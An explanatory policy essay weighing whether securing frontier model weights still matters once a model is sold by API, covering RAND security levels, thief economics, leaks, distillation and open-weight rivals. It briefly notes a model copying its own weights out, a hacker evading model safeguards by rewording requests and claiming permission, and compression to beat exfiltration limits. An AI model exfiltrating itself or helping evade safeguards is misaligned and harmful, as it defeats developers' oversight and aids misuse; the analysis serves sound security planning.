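# Whether weight security still matters once a frontier model is available by API

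## What an API user has and what a weight thief would have

Model weights are the numbers an artificial intelligence model learns in training, which hold its abilities. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the company's computers run the model and return the answer. Weight security means keeping outsiders from copying the weights. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable of their time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary with stolen weights could erase years of a country's technological advantage.

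API sales complicate the case for weight security. Someone who wants a frontier model to write software, or to help with a crime, can already open an account and ask, subject to the developer's checks. If having the weights would add little to that access, a developer with a limited security budget might do better to spend it on protecting models it has not yet released.

### Weights and what it takes to run them

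A language model's weights are the learned values it uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a question. Training sets these values by running the model through many examples, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains in its study of openly available models. For a large language model, the examples amount to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

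*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids that cost. According to the report, the thief would then need only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

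RAND put the file size of frontier models in the terabytes. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which fits on a drive that a person can carry. Copying it over a network takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or about six months at one megabit per second. Size therefore helps the defender somewhat, and RAND's stricter recommendations include hardware that caps how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such caps were extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and badly disruptive to legitimate work.

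Running a model takes more equipment than storing it, because the weights have to sit in the fast memory of the chips that do the calculating. At 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, the two-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips to run. A thief can shrink the file by rounding the weights to lower precision (quantization), though this usually reduces quality somewhat. RAND estimated in 2024 that once the machines are in place, generating a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) costs less than half a cent.

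### Who controls what

An API customer never receives a copy of the weights. Every request passes through the developer's servers, where the developer can screen it, record it, charge for it or refuse it. These checks, and the refusals that developers train into the model, make up its safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

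Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. The customer can use the changed model, but its weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, let anyone download the weights.

| Kind of access | Who can filter requests | Who can log use | Who can modify the model | Who can withdraw access | Who can inspect the weights |
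|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| API with fine-tuning | Developer | Developer | Developer; customers within the developer's limits | Developer | Developer |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone | Nobody, once copies have spread | Anyone |
| Stolen weights | The thief | The thief | The thief, on the stolen copy | Nobody, short of seizing every copy | The thief, as well as the developer |

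Losing the ability to withdraw a model, shown in the "withdraw" column, is the hardest loss to reverse. Hosting sites can take down an open-weight model, but people who have the file can keep sharing it. NTIA cites the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no central party can shut off.

According to the table, a thief has the same access as anyone with an open-weight model, but in practice the risks can differ. A developer that plans to publish weights can prepare, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data. A developer that expects to keep the weights may rely instead on filters and account checks, which are not part of the stolen file. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to carry the risks of open ones, potentially without any of the mitigations. A thief may also keep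 the file private, in which case fewer people can misuse the model than after an open release, though the public may never learn of the theft.

### Released, restricted and unreleased models

How much a thief could get without stealing the weights depends on who is allowed to use the model. A released model is one the public can use by API while the weights stay with the developer. Under restricted release, only selected customers have API access. An unreleased model is one that outsiders cannot use, though the developer's staff may use it heavily.

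One model can pass through all of these stages. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a draft announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered far ahead of others at hacking. Anthropic planned to give early access first to organisations that would use the model to strengthen their own software. The following month, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described how outsiders had reportedly reached the model by guessing where it was located. A lapse like this lets unauthorised people use a model, but it does not give them its weights.

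The weights need protection at every stage. RAND listed five settings where they are exposed: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, the public API, and installations on customers' premises. Withholding a model removes the API from that list but leaves the training and research systems, where staff handle the model most freely.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts potential thieves into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time, money and prior access an operation can draw on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same classes to the theft of know-how about building models.

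| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Many intelligence services, on standard operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
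| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders fit the OC3 row awkwardly. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but starts with access to the company's systems. RAND groups them together because defending against either takes a similar investment.

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes, so a developer at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation. SL2 is mostly good industry practice applied without gaps. At SL3 the developer gives fewer people access to the weights and makes them work through software that hinders copying. SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware and requires four independent layers of defence. SL5 requires eight, and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use.

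RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024. It also thought that no developer could use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a particular problem for released models because customers expect an API to be online at all hours, which limits how far a developer can isolate the weights behind it. Developers aim for different security levels, and some have made no public security commitment.

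All five classes consist of people. A model that copies its own weights out of the developer's systems is a separate problem, which depends on the model's behaviour rather than a thief's incentives.

### Known leaks and thefts

The best-known loss of weights was a leak from a limited release. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that in March a user of the message board 4chan posted a file-sharing link to two of the models, which anyone could then download. Because Meta was already giving the files to outsiders, they could leak without a break-in at Meta. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly, citing LLaMA and a model whose leak Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

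As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed public example of weight theft from a developer's own systems. They did note other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email.

The incidents of 2026 mostly involve assets other than model weights. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, covers two of them. Anthropic exposed 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, through a packaging error. The company also accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract the abilities of its Claude model. This method, called distillation, trains one model on another's outputs and does not involve taking the weights.

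In the autumn OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, and US prosecutors charged one of its engineers. OpenAI said it had lost no weights, source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). Prosecutors have not alleged that a foreign government was behind the bugging. The charge remains unproven, and the trial is set for 20 January (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

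No theft of frontier weights appears to have been publicly confirmed in 2026 either, but that is only modestly reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by such groups last for years before anyone notices. A state with a stolen model would also have good reason to use it secretly.

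### The marginal gain from theft

Debates about open-weight models already rely on a comparison that carries over to theft. NTIA and Bengio and colleagues discuss the *marginal risk* of publishing a model, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The equivalent for a thief is the marginal gain:

**marginal gain = value of holding the weights − value of the best substitute − cost of stealing them**

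The best substitute is whatever would serve the thief best without a theft, which may be an API account, an open-weight model, a model trained on the API's outputs, or a model the thief has built alone. The cost of stealing includes the operation and the consequences of getting caught. Releasing a model by API tends to raise the value of the best substitute, while better security raises the cost of stealing.

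Whether weight security still matters depends on the thief. A small example shows why, using invented figures in millions of dollars and assuming that the model is on public sale.

- **A criminal gang** wants help with fraud and break-ins. The weights would be worth 2 to it, but an open-weight model with its refusals removed does most of the same work and is worth 1.5. Stealing costs 1, the top of the OC3 budget. The gain is 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the gang would still have to find chips to run the model on.
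- **A rival company** values the weights at 300, because they would save it a training run. Its own model, together with what it can learn through the API, is worth 240. Stealing costs 80, nearly all of it the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. The gain is −20.
- **A state** values the weights at 1,000, for secret work that it cannot send through a foreign company's servers, where the company could log the requests and close the account. Its best substitute is worth only 400. Stealing costs 10, the top of the OC4 budget, and the gain is 590.

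Suppose the developer had not released the model through an API. The gang's gain from stealing, and so its decision, would stay the same, because its substitute is an open-weight model. The rival would lose what it learned through the API, so the value of its substitute would fall to, say, 150. Its gain from stealing would then rise from −20 to 70, which would make theft worthwhile.

Security can also change whether theft is worthwhile for the state. If only a billion-dollar OC5 operation could get past the developer's defences, the state's gain would fall from 590 to −400. The real deterrent would be weaker because, as RAND points out, a state that has already built its hacking tools and networks pays much less for one more operation than the full cost of developing them.

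The formula measures the thief's gain, which can be far smaller than everyone else's loss. A gang that would profit only slightly from the theft might still do enormous damage with the model. Bengio and colleagues raise a related problem with open releases, where the total risk can become large even though each release may add only an acceptable amount.

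## The view that release removes most of what a thief would gain

Several writers have given reasons to think that a thief would gain little from the weights of a model already available by API. Their arguments can be combined into one case, though no single writer has defended all of it.

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Dave Banerjee, contains most of the parts of this argument. It lists seven considerations, and Banerjee describes it as hastily written. Two of them are reasons not to steal, as a reader pointed out in the comments: the thief would make no money by selling access to the model, and would learn little about how to build the next one. Another four are motives for theft. A thief might strip out the safeguards for misuse, sell the weights to a state, get hold of a model before its release, or publish the weights out of a belief in open software. The seventh is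 a model that copies itself out, which involves no human thief.

Banerjee doubts that a thief could profit from reselling a model, but sees "decent value" in stealing an unreleased one, mainly if it would speed up the thief's own AI research. Once the developer releases the model, stealing it no longer gives the thief that head start.

### Renting the same ability

The obvious alternative to stealing a model is paying to use it. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US government commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited "until recently". In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), he gave Anthropic's Mythos as one reason for the change, because outsiders could not try the model and China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. A foreign government would not have to steal a publicly sold model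 to find this out.

American developers refuse to serve customers in China, and China's firewall blocks their services, but customers get around both barriers. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe the routes in a September 2026 advisory on distillation. Chinese firms use cloud providers, resellers that obscure who the user is, premium subscriptions shared among teams, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". These firms mainly want outputs for training their own models, but the same routes would work for someone who only wanted to use the model.

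Some hackers already rent access to AI models rather than steal them. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic models for a series of real intrusions, linking about twenty AI models for different purposes. The tools and techniques were ordinary, and the AI contributed by trying many approaches. The case supports the view that renting can be good enough even for espionage. It also shows the drawback of renting, because the attack was discovered through the attacker's use of Anthropic's models.

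### Selling access to a stolen model

A thief might instead sell access to the model. Banerjee expects this to fail because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices.

Scale lowers the cost per token because chips have to read weights from memory to produce each token, and one reading can serve several requests when they run together as a batch. *Humains-Junior* (2025) gives figures for a small model of 3.8 billion weights on one chip rented at $3.67 an hour. Handling requests one at a time costs about $35 per million tokens, while handling them in batches of 8 to 16 costs about $2.

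A frontier-sized model makes idle time more expensive, because the thief has to pay for many chips at once. The two-terabyte model described earlier needs at least 25 chips, which would cost about $92 an hour to rent at $3.67 an hour each. The table assumes that every request produces 45 tokens a second, the speed of the small model, however many requests run together. This understates the thief's costs, because real systems slow down under load and each request needs extra memory, which the table leaves out.

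| Requests running at once, day and night | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162,000 | $566 |
| 10 | 1.6 million | $57 |
| 100 | 16 million | $5.66 |
| 700 | 113 million | $0.81 |

Suppose, for example, that the developer charges $10 per million tokens. The thief then loses money until about 57 requests are running around the clock. Competing with cheaper models would be harder. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charges at most $0.83 per million tokens for its flagship V4-Pro, according to Digital Pakistan. A thief with a better model could charge more than that, but would still have to find customers. Anthropic has about 40 million small customers and more than 11,900 that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, according to Sacra, a research firm.

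The developer's profit margin determines how far a thief could undercut it. Lorica (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO*, citing the company's share-sale filing, that Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the June quarter of 2026. Sacra puts the figure for the following quarter at $1.72. This spending includes training, which a thief avoids, so the computing needed to serve customers took less than 48 cents of each dollar of revenue in the June quarter and less than 58 cents in the next. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates a gross margin of about 44 percent, which implies costs of about 56 cents per dollar of revenue.

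On these figures, a thief as efficient as Anthropic could break even at about half the API price. A thief with double Anthropic's costs would have little or no room to undercut it. Developers can also respond by cutting prices. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) finds that the lowest prices on the market are already below the cost of serving the model, and that borrowed money covers the gap.

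A state may not care about making a profit. Lohn lists weakening American companies' markets as one of China's possible reasons for theft, and a government with that aim could subsidise the service or give the model away.

### Running it privately

A thief who only wants to use the model needs no customers, but the savings are modest at small scale. Running 100 requests at a time, around the clock, the 25 chips produce about 142 billion tokens a year. Those tokens would cost $1.4 million at the assumed API price and $0.8 million on the thief's own machines. The $0.6 million saved would not cover a $1 million intrusion within a year, and covering a $10 million intrusion in that time would take about 400 equally busy chips.

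Few criminal gangs have that much work for a model. A large technology company easily could, so the cost argument is weak in its case. The risk of exposure deters it instead, because hundreds of employees would have to use a stolen model without anyone revealing it.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks running costs could become the main expense even for large users. Developers can improve a model's answers by using more computing power for each query, for instance by letting it reason for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) imagines that training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 while the computing power spent on each use rises a hundredfold. A thief would still have to pay for every use, and would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord estimates is falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, GPT-4's reported training cost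 of $78 million would shrink to about $5 million in two years. Running the model at the scale on which people use leading models would cost far more.

Ord's conclusion depends on how developers use their computing power. If they use it to generate better training material, the weights themselves improve, and a thief gets the improvement without paying for the computing. Ord calls the effects in that case "more ambiguous".

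The same trade-off improves the models a thief could use instead of stolen weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that smaller models can, within limits, match larger ones by using more computing power per task. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in computing power per task is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power would therefore need about 27 times as much per task to catch up, if it could catch up at all. A thief might accept that for a few hard problems, but one who planned heavy use would have a reason to want the stronger weights, especially if short of chips.

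### Chip export controls

US export controls make chips scarcer for China, the state that American officials worry about most. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* reports that separate controls on chipmaking equipment have limited how many Ascend chips Huawei can produce.

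DeepSeek's experience shows that a company needs computing power as well as weights to serve a model widely. When it launched V4-Pro in 2026, DeepSeek said in its technical report that a shortage of high-end computing power left the model's throughput "very limited". China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened* notes that DeepSeek tied future price cuts to shipments of Huawei's next chips. A Chinese company that stole an American model would face the same hardware shortage.

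Export controls can keep a stolen model from serving a mass market, but they would hardly constrain a smaller operation, such as one run by an intelligence agency. According to BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 & Huawei Ascend 950PR*, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and Huawei's Ascend 950PR has 112 gigabytes of memory. Stored at four bits each, the weights fill 800 gigabytes, so eight chips can hold them, and sixteen would leave more memory for requests. Huawei reportedly aimed to ship about 750,000 chips of the 950 series in 2026, according to domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race*. At sixteen chips per copy, one percent of those chips could run about 470 copies of a stolen model of similar size. Chinese companies have also smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, according to Lohn.

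### Learning from the weights, or selling them

A rival might want the weights as a guide to building its own models. Banerjee thinks they would reveal little beyond the architecture. One exception would be a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because the thief could ask it for trade secrets. But Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of those secrets already.

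Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also worries more about the theft of knowledge than of existing models. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines someone who sees no hurry about security saying "who cares if GPT-4 weights are stolen". He does not dispute the remark about GPT-4, but replies that the laboratories already have the methods for far more powerful future models, and that these methods need protection years before those models' weights do.

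Banerjee suggests that a state might pay a thief more than $100 million for frontier weights but doubts that they are worth that much. The likely buyers are the few countries competing to build the most advanced AI. They would have the same trouble as the thief making money from the model or learning from it, and if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, they could get nearly the same thing by waiting. Release does help the seller in one way, because a buyer can check that the stolen copy is genuine by comparing its answers with the API's.

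### Getting caught

A thief who offers the model to the public also gives the developer a chance to recognise it. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, so that the developer could type the phrase into a suspicious service and watch for the response. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) consider hidden marks in the weights an effective and cheap way to trace a stolen copy.

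Developers may be able to recognise a stolen model without preparing in advance. The tool LLMmap identifies the model behind an application by sending it specially written questions. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security research, reports that LLMmap told 42 model versions apart with over 95 percent accuracy in eight exchanges. That figure is probably too optimistic for theft, because a model that a thief has retrained to disguise it is harder to recognise than a known version.

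Exposure would bring lawsuits for a company and a diplomatic row for a state, so Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights. None of these methods works on a model the thief keeps on a private network.

### Saving a rare intrusion

The case against stealing a released model is strongest if a state can break in only once. Banerjee raises this possibility because a developer that discovers a theft will tighten its security, but would not be surprised if attackers had many chances. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, Chinese leaders believe they can steal an American company's weights "perhaps only once". They have to choose between stealing Agent-1, which is already on sale, and waiting for a better model, by which time security may have improved. They end up with Agent-1's successor, Agent-2.

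A state that can steal only one model has to choose between taking the released model now and waiting for the next one, and the choice depends on how likely its intrusion is to keep working. In the invented example given earlier, a state gained $590 million by stealing a released model. Suppose the next model would bring a gain of $1.5 billion. If the intrusion has a 60 percent chance of still working by then, waiting is worth $900 million on average and the state should wait. At 30 percent, waiting is worth only $450 million, so the state should steal the released model now. A developer that is improving its security quickly may therefore push a state to act sooner.

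### Which thieves the case covers

The arguments apply unevenly to different thieves, and several rest on facts that are in dispute.

| Reason not to steal | Criminals | Rival companies | States | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ability is already on sale | Only for uses the safeguards let through | Mostly holds | Holds for work a foreign developer may see | What an API refuses |
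| Selling access would lose money | Holds | Weaker for firms with many chips | Holds, but a state may accept losses | Supply of chips |
| Weights teach little | Irrelevant | Central | Matters to states with their own AI developers | What weights reveal, and how much a rival can copy through the API |
| Buyers would pay little | Matters most, since gangs would want to sell | Rarely relevant | Rarely relevant | How far behind open-weight models are |
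| Public use exposes the thief | Weak deterrent | Strong deterrent | Strong, unless use stays secret | Whether the thief needs the public |
| Break-ins are too scarce to waste | Rarely applies | Rarely applies | Holds if one theft closes the way in | Whether better, unreleased models are within reach |

Nearly all of these reasons concern money or competition between developers. They don't apply in the same way to misuse, which Banerjee still lists as a motive, with mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as examples. Someone who wants help that every API refuses may need only a few thousand tokens. Even at $566 per million tokens, the least efficient rate in the table above, ten thousand tokens cost less than $6, and renting all 25 chips for a month would cost about $67,000.

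## The view that released weights are still worth defending

Misuse is also the main worry of Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study of weight security. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said that almost nothing would stop a thief from abusing the model once the developer's safeguards were gone.

Nevo and his co-authors (RAND, 2024) assumed that customers would typically use the model through an API. They saw no value in securing a particular copy of a model once its weights are public, but they did not make the same exception for models sold by API.

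### Losing control for good

If a model sold by API turns out to help with something dangerous, its developer can add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it, and the change reaches every customer at once. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with open-weight models, whose developers can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Someone who stole the weights would have even less reason to install a correction.

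A developer can restrict API access after release, but it cannot recall stolen weights. This matters because developers release models before they know everything the models can do. Suppose a developer learns six months after release that its model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. It can block such requests the same day, but if someone stole the weights in the second month, the thief still has a model that will give the instructions.

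How much a developer loses when its weights are stolen depends on how well it was using its control over the model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using two commercial models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time the hacker reworded the request and stressed that he had permission. Stolen weights would have added little to what he already had. But a developer that learns of such a customer can close the account, which it could not do if he were running stolen weights himself.

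*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises another doubt about how much control an API preserves. It points out that customers can also remove a model's trained refusals through a fine-tuning API, so restricting access to weights blocks only one way of doing this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) acknowledges this but notes that removal is far cheaper when the weights are public, and that nobody can then reverse it.

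### Thieves without a developer's constraints

Bengio and colleagues also argue that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage AI companies to deploy their models safely. Unlike a terrorist group, a company could expect lawsuits and lost customers if its model contributed to a massacre, so it has a reason to pay for testing and filters even if they make the product slightly worse.

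Rival companies and states fear exposure, which gives them a reason to hide the model but not necessarily to use it safely.

Nevo cites ChaosGPT as evidence that some people would use a model destructively. Within a month of GPT-4's launch, someone had set up the program, which used GPT-4 to pursue the goal of destroying humanity. It did not get far. The episode supports his point about motives, but it is weak evidence that weight security matters, since the program's creator did not need to steal GPT-4's weights.

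### From one theft to many copies

Files are easy to copy, so one theft can supply many users. Breaking into a well-defended company may take the skills of a major intelligence service, but almost anyone can download a leaked file. A theft by a state could therefore give criminals a model they could never have stolen themselves.

The danger grows with the number of groups that hold the weights. Suppose ten groups have copies and each has a 5 percent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If a state kept the only stolen copy in one secure facility, the chance would be 5 percent on the same assumption. The argument therefore applies most strongly to thieves who mean to sell or share the weights, and less strongly to a state that wants to keep them to itself.

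### Competition and misuse

One objection to defending released weights is that developers soon replace their models with better ones. When Rodriguez raised this, Nevo replied that it depends on what the defender is worried about.

In strategic competition, countries want more capable models than their rivals have, so a stolen model loses value as other models improve. Nevo accepted this, but thought a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The risk of misuse depends on whether the stolen model can do a particular harmful thing. If it can, Nevo said, it makes no difference that the company has a more capable model a few months later.

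Suppose a harmful task requires an ability of 80 on some scale. A thief steals a model that scores 100, and a year later the best model scores 150. The stolen model is now well behind the best one, but the thief can still use it to carry out the task.

Nevo's estimate of "years of advantage" now looks too high. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. Stealing a closed model therefore saves the thief roughly that much time, unless the thief can use it to speed up its own research.

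The evidence for Nevo's concern about misuse has become stronger. In 2024, he thought language models were close to giving useful help with biology, but was unsure whether they would make a decisive difference. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), he reported that models could now design and synthesise potentially concerning products by operating laboratories over the internet, with no humans involved. He also reported that they were getting closer to making pathogens on their own.

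However, a fixed level of ability may become less dangerous over time. In hacking, defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws that an older stolen model would exploit. Nevo expects attackers to have the advantage in the near term, until defenders catch up. Attackers could do a lot of damage even if that period is short. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a working attack fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. The article adds that detection and countermeasures take longer to scale up against biological threats. Nevo's argument is therefore strongest for biology, where a stolen model could stay dangerous long after better models have replaced it.

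### Brundage's case for protecting weights

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, defends weight security against people he calls "security doomers", who think companies cannot protect AI systems from the most capable states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. Brundage agrees that companies cannot protect everything, but thinks they can protect the weights of their most capable models.

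Brundage first considered whether distillation makes weight security pointless. DeepSeek had recently released R1, which some people suspected was trained partly on outputs from OpenAI's o1. He answered that even if this were true, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He also expected some attackers to need the original weights, for instance when the quality of the base model matters a great deal. The base model is the model before the later training that shapes its behaviour, and a thief planning extensive further training would want a strong one.

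Distillation is harder to dismiss in 2026. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the US agencies' September advisory accused six China-based firms of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Campaigns of that size suggest that the firms value the outputs, but not that the resulting models equal the originals. Distillation works only on answers the API will give, so it is less useful to someone who wants help the API refuses. Brundage's reply still holds, but a company that can distil a model on this scale has less to gain from stealing its weights than he suggested in 2025.

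He next argues that some weights will always be worth protecting, such as those of models that cost billions of dollars to train, learned from very sensitive data or perform very sensitive tasks. Events in 2026 have supported this argument. Mythos is a clear example, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that the theft of models at its level could lead to faster cyberattacks or new pandemics.

But even if some weights need protection, released weights may not. A company would be unlikely to sell the public a model trained on secret data, and Anthropic planned to restrict early access to Mythos. Brundage himself treats which weights to protect and whether to develop the means of protecting them as separate questions. His argument mainly supports developing the means early. Bengio and colleagues estimate that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years, far longer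 than the gap between one model and the next. A company that waits until it has a model that clearly needs such protection will therefore start too late.

Brundage's most distinctive argument is that weights are easier to guard than ideas. A researcher can remember an important training method and pass it on in a sentence or two, but nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. A thief has to copy the weights electronically, and caps on outgoing data can slow that down. Hardly anyone needs direct access to the file, since customers and most researchers only need to send the model requests.

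Nevo calculates how limiting access reduces the chance of a leak. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98 percent confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. With five employees, the chance of a leak falls to about 10 percent. A company can restrict access to weights more easily than access to ideas, because researchers need the ideas to do their jobs.

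Constant public use need not rule out strong protection. Brundage compares weights to the private keys that secure communication on the internet. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while people worldwide rely on them. A model is much harder to protect than a key because it has to run on many chips and send out long answers, but the example is still evidence against the idea that a widely used secret can't be kept.

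In later RAND work that supports the comparison, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to leak through a casual conversation at a party. They also warn that a method can be worth more than any single model, because a thief can use it to build successive generations of models. This limits Brundage's argument, since the easiest asset to protect may not be the most valuable. But a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and staff to train a model, whereas stolen weights are useful as soon as the thief can run them. A state with its own AI industry might prefer the method, while a group planning an attack would want the weights.

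The size of the file offers less protection than it once seemed to. Brown and colleagues argue that thieves could compress weights aggressively before sending them out of a data centre. If a thief could shrink the two-terabyte model tenfold, sending it at one megabit per second would take less than three weeks instead of six months. A company would have less time to notice the transfer, or would need a stricter limit on outgoing data. Nevo still considers it extremely difficult to keep out the most capable states, though RAND has since recommended data-centre designs meant to withstand them. Brundage has good reason to say that weights are easier to protect than ideas, but it remains uncertain whether companies can protect them from every state.

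### Open-weight models beyond anyone's control

A skeptic can accept most of these arguments and still question what a theft would change. If people can download a similar model for free, the developer has already lost the control that weight security is supposed to preserve. Nevo's account of misuse strengthens this objection, because if a harmful task requires only a fixed level of ability, stolen weights add little once an open-weight model reaches that level.

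Uren thinks hacking is close to that point. He cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks. Kimi 2.5 was released in late January 2026, about two months after Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. Uren says the Addis Ababa hacker could now get the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on his own machine. He concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on making computer systems more secure.

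To answer Uren, defenders of weight security would have to show that a stolen model could cause harm that no open-weight model could yet cause. His own example leaves that possibility open, because Kimi 2.5 was worse than the closed models at finding and exploiting new flaws. He also says that open-weight models speed up experts' work but cannot yet run a complete hacking campaign on request.

Scores on general benchmarks would not show whether an open-weight model could do as much harm as a closed one. An open-weight model might match a closed one at mathematics and programming but know much less about dangerous biology, because its developer removed that material from the training data. A better test would strip the safeguards from both models, train each further as an attacker would, and compare how well they complete a whole harmful task in a controlled setting. The Singapore Consensus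 cautions that researchers do not yet know how to reliably estimate the worst a model could do after such tampering.

If the test found a gap, it would probably be temporary. Sytsma argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) that once a developer has demonstrated an ability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall and more people have an incentive to acquire it. Weight security can therefore delay misuse but seldom prevent it permanently. The delay is most valuable if others use it to repair software or prepare medical countermeasures. Uren also has reason to want the extra time, because he expects the security improvements he recommends to be "a heavy lift".

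## The view that unreleased models should come first

A thief who wants an unreleased model usually has no API, distilled copy or open-weight equivalent to use instead, so some writers conclude that theft before release is the more serious danger.

Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya make this argument in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They consider a country whose developers are close behind the American ones. If that country waits months for a model to go on sale before stealing it, it stays behind. To reach the front, it has to steal internal models as soon as training ends. When they wrote, the cost of training a frontier model was approaching $1 billion, so a finished model was already an attractive target.

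The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from before the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, makes a similar case and adds that Chinese developers could get around US chip controls by distilling a stolen model into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The article calls this "take and transfer". The thief would still need some chips to run the original, but the 25-chip system described earlier, handling 100 requests at once, would produce about 390 million tokens of training text a day. Chinese firms already distil released models through APIs, so they would need to steal a model for this purpose mainly while it is unavailable.

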